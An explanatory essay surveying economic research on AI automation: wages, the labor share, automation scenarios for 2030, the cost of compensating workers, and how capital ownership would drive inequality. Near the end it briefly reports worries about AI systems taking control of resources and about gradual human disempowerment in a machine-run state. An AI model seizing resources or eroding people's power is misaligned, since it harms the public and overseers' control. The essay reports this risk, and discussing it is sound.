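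He also finds that the effect on individual workers depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, total wages rise smoothly as firms gradually automate. If compute is plentiful and the limit is algorithms, each breakthrough can cut the pay of a whole group of workers at once. Workers lose their scarcity premium when machines can do the last task that their skills are good for.

### Work that people want done by humans

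Wages need not collapse in any of these cases if people keep wanting humans to do some kinds of work. Korinek distinguishes temporary obstacles to automation, such as slow adoption, mistrust and legal requirements, from more lasting reasons to prefer people, as in childcare, sport and religion. He also thinks AI developers may need people to judge whether AI systems act in line with human values.

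He expects many of these niches to erode, because a customer who insists on a human therapist gives up more quality as machines improve. Restrepo similarly argues that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, so the cost of that compute would cap the therapist's pay. "Supplementary" work, which the economy can grow without, might stay with humans indefinitely, but only because their wages would be too low to make automation worthwhile.

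The cap on wages disappears if customers care about a service being performed by a human, because no amount of compute can turn a robot into a human athlete. Wages then depend on how well other goods substitute for these human services. If they substitute poorly, as in the task model, nearly all income goes to labor once output nears its ceiling. If they substitute well, for example because people are happy to watch robot soccer instead, labor's share could still fall to zero.

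Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. This result assumes that everyone can do those jobs. In their version where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group may earn rising wages while everyone else earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

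Economic theory doesn't determine how much people will pay for human services. In some standard growth models, new products reduce an old product's share of spending to zero without reducing the amount people spend on it. Trammell and Korinek point out that total spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero, although motor vehicles and motorboats took over most of their work. This is only partly reassuring about wages, because people can breed fewer horses when demand falls, but the human workforce doesn't adjust that way.

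### Why steering technology would be hard to sustain

Governments could try to protect wages by encouraging inventions that make workers more productive. Once machines can replace workers, though, the market no longer favors such inventions, and a government would have to work against inventors' incentives for as long as it wanted to keep the labor share up. If it succeeded, the task would become harder, because higher wages would make even expensive robots worth building. Trammell and Korinek conclude that steering technology toward labor permanently would probably be very inefficient, and therefore very difficult.

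Korinek and Suh estimate how much output would be lost under a related policy, in which a government limits automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, the government begins to limit automation in year 14, and wages then keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The loss is small at first, so a delay of a few years would sacrifice fairly little output, but it eventually grows to almost all of what the economy could have produced. Korinek prefers to let output grow and give a small part of it to the workers whose labor has lost value.

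## What data, scenarios and ownership say about who gains

Most of the results so far depend on capital becoming a gross substitute for labor. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus looked for signs that this was happening. He used "singularity" for the point after which progress in computing makes growth speed up indefinitely. In one of his simulations, the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital is 1.25 and capital-augmenting technology improves by 10 percent a year. Growth accelerates and capital's share of income slowly rises, even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

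Nordhaus proposed six tests. Capital should substitute easily for labor, and productivity growth and capital's share of income should both rise. Capital should grow faster than output, computers and software should make up a growing share of capital, and more productivity growth should be missing from the official accounts.

The reasoning behind the test for computing also applies to what people buy. Suppose computing gets 30 percent cheaper each year relative to everything else. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and other goods is 0.5, people buy about 20 percent more computing relative to other goods each year, but their relative spending on it falls by 16 percent. If the elasticity is 1.5, relative spending rises by 20 percent a year, and computing eventually accounts for nearly all spending. So if computing's share of spending stays small while its price falls rapidly,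 other goods are still the bottleneck.

Four of the six predictions failed, according to *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the paper. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and he published the final version in 2021. Trammell and Korinek still agree with him in their 2025 revision. They add in a footnote that one of them has extended the analysis to 2025 with the same result, and has found little sign that the supply chains for robots and computers are starting to run without labor.

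### Newer figures

Trammell also works on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows twelve indicators of this kind for the United States. As of July 1, 2026, the researchers rated two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and saw nothing decisive overall. The two rated as strong evidence were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. The researchers rated growth in output and productivity as neutral.

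The "strong" rating for the capital share is easy to misread. The researchers compare each indicator with its estimated level in 2010, allowing for its usual fluctuations, so a rise that began long before today's AI counts as evidence, and they describe the capital share as continuing its historical upward trend. Another of their measures is more specific to self-replicating machines. It is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that ends up with owners of capital, counted across the whole supply chain. This share would be 100 percent if machines could make machines unaided, but it is flat or slightly falling.

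PIMCO's *Why US Productivity Gains No Longer Reach Workers* reports that labor's share of American income fell in the third quarter of 2025 to its lowest level in nearly eight decades of data. Productivity was growing by about 2 percent a year. This is bad for workers, who are getting a smaller share of an economy that isn't growing any faster.

These data are a weaker guide to the future than to the present. Trammell and Korinek point out that if automated research sets off the change, economic statistics would show almost no sign of it beforehand. Korinek and colleagues likewise think the small effects on jobs so far could mean either that AI will matter little or that a much larger change has only just begun.

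### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues therefore calculate what different assumptions about AI would imply, without attaching probabilities to them. They divide American workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others. In the model, AI directly affects only cognitive tasks, and robotics does not progress rapidly. In the extreme scenario, AI affects about half of cognitive work by 2030 and more than doubles productivity on it. AI does 90 percent of that work without a person, and no new tasks for people appear.

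| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
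| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. They receive 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger, which equals about 60 percent of output without AI. Practically all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. The wage bill of cognitive occupations is 31 percent lower, and almost one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed. Other occupations gain nearly as much, so an electrician, for example, would do very well.

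The average wage in the extreme scenario depends heavily on how readily the economy can add capital, which nobody has measured for this situation. The wage ends up 9 percent below the no-AI path if capital is slow to respond, and 30 percent above it if investors supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return. Wage flexibility matters particularly for cognitive workers. If their wages could adjust at once, few would be unemployed, but their pay would be 42 percent lower.

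The model probably understates some people's losses. In it, everyone within a group earns the same wage, and an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's pay. Korinek and colleagues cite evidence that displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10 to 20 percent of their earnings, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation.

### How large a transfer workers would need

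The economist Alex Tabarrok draws an optimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, starts from an economy that would grow by 2 percent a year without AI and pay 60 percent of output to workers. If AI raises growth to g, workers as a group are no worse off after ten years as long as their share is at least

0.60 × [1.02/(1 + g)]^10

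With 5 percent growth, the labor share can fall to 45 percent before workers lose anything, and with 10 percent growth it can fall to 28 percent. Tabarrok considers a case where growth is 10 percent but the labor share drops to 23 percent, and a transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP would make up the difference.

If output were ten times what it would have been without AI and people earned no wages, 6 percent of GDP would replace everything they would otherwise have earned. Fast growth makes compensation affordable even in the models where wages collapse. Compensation is harder when AI replaces many workers without making the economy much more productive. Korinek and colleagues find such a case within their range of assumptions. In that case, GDP is 7 percent higher than it would be without AI, but total labor income is lower, and fully compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the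 gain in GDP.

In the extreme scenario, the same compensation would cost about 9 percent of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues write that transfers this large in response to new technology are unprecedented, and that past compensation for displaced workers mostly did not happen on its own.

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, finds this too pessimistic. Over ten years, much of the adjustment could happen as accountants retire and young people choose nursing over accounting. Governments could also tax consumption more and labor less, which would help workers without raising total revenue. They have found large sums quickly before, as in 2020, when American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP.

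His first point is little help to a 45-year-old accountant, and the unemployment benefits of 2020 were a temporary emergency measure. Still, he makes a good case that rich countries could afford to compensate workers. Whether they would is a political question, and it becomes more pressing as a larger share of income goes to capital.

### Who would own the machines

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revisit Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* and ask what happens when nearly all income comes from capital. Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

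In the past, saving by the rich also helped workers, because it added capital, which lowered the return on capital and raised wages. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. If the owners keep digging new ones, the price of water falls so far that their combined income drops, and everyone else benefits. Once machines are close substitutes for people, adding capital does little to lower its return or raise wages, so the income stays with the owners.

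Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel estimate that the American Gini for publicly traded shares is well over 0.9. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of the shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 percent. The poorer half's main asset is often a house, which is of little use to an automated economy.

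The gap would keep widening if the rich continued to save more or earn more on their savings. They can already invest in fast-growing private companies that most people cannot buy into, and such companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 percent since 2000. If two families start with equal wealth, and one's grows by 10 percent a year while the other's grows by 8 percent, the first will be two and a half times as rich as the second after 50 years and more than six times as rich after a century. New founders now displace some old fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns.

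If labor no longer mattered, poor countries would lose their main way of catching up. They have grown faster than rich ones in recent decades by importing equipment and know-how that make their underused labor more productive. Countries' relative incomes per person would instead stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they start with. Natural resources would help some countries, but income from those resources is a small share of world income. Poor countries could still become much richer, even if they stopped closing the gap with rich ones.

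### What critics say about the essay

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) discusses the essay's claims that labor's share will go to zero and that a global progressive capital tax is then "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. He complains that he kept losing track of the argument's separate parts, such as how easily machines replace workers, how investment returns differ and who actually pays a tax. Separating them does help, because a labor share of zero would make incomes as unequal as wealth, but inequality would keep growing only if some people also saved more or earned higher returns than others.

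In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points to assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. People have to survive the transition, remain the main owners of capital and invest sensibly while machines outthink them. Governments also have to respect private property forever, however large the fortunes become. If any of these assumptions fails, the descendants of today's investors may not end up with the wealth either.

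In January 2026, Trammell and Patel conceded that a tax on consumption, like one on capital, could equalize what people have after tax. They write that only redistributing capital can keep wealth and pre-tax income from becoming extremely unequal. A capital tax is therefore less essential for giving everyone a good income than for keeping ownership, and the power that comes with it, widely spread.

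### What governments could tax

Both kinds of tax would have problems. In an economy where capital drives growth, taxing it slows growth by discouraging saving. Capital could also leave more easily, because robot factories don't need a local workforce. An investor who sends all new investment to a low-tax country would have twice as much capital there as in a high-tax one after around a decade at a 5 percent return, or after a year at a 100 percent return. A tax haven that attracted enough capital might also outgrow the countries pressuring it, which is why Trammell and Patel want the tax to be global. A land tax would avoid both problems but could not raise more than land earns.

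Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect today's taxes to become irrelevant one after another. Governments now rely mainly on taxing labor income. Once people earn little from work, consumption taxes would have to take over, which fits Tabarrok's proposal. Later, autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources themselves. Human consumption is then too small a part of the economy to tax, and capital income becomes the main source of revenue.

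How well people could live on investments or transfers depends on what they start with. At a 20 percent return, a household with $100,000 in shares would earn $20,000 a year, while a household without savings would earn nothing at any return. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people with little savings might be unable to support themselves if AI takes their jobs, so they compare proposals for universal redistribution. Trammell and Patel, however, note that absolute wages might be very high after full automation, and their main concern is inequality. They also worry that some people would spend their capital and leave their descendants with no way to earn it back, so they suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend it.

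### Bargaining power without work

Neither NBER version of the review models how people would get governments or owners to share the gains. The closest passage is in the 2023 conclusion, where Trammell and Korinek discuss the danger of AI systems taking control of resources. They find some comfort in models where labor keeps a significant share of income, because people stay essential as long as their work is a bottleneck. They worry more about models in which capital can grow, do research and improve itself without human input.

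The same reasoning applies to politics. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay from an online forum, argues that AI that replaces labor would give societies less reason to care about people and would entrench whoever already holds power. The blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* says even slight redistribution might make the poor very rich in such a world, but predicts less redistribution than today because governments would no longer need productive citizens.

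Trammell and Patel are more hopeful, at least while democracy lasts. They expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, since governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. They also argue that people can have political power without being needed in production, because power can come from the ability to cause destruction, which AI might spread widely. They admit that democracy would not survive by default, and compare preserving it to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit.

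A commenter who says they worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, objected to the essay. They argue that citizens have influence partly because states depend on human thinking, need people to serve as soldiers and police, and have to fear revolts. The commenter expects these sources of influence to weaken at about the same time as labor's share of income falls. They add that weapons that threaten people would give citizens little bargaining power against a state run mostly by machines, and might give that state a reason to control its population more tightly.

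The objection is strongest against relying on the threat of violence, which would be an awful basis for a welfare state anyway. It is weaker against elections and laws, which can outlast the conditions that produced them, though nobody knows for how long. Spreading ownership early would give people an income that doesn't depend on each year's budget, but they would still depend on the state, because shares have value only while courts and police enforce the owners' claims.
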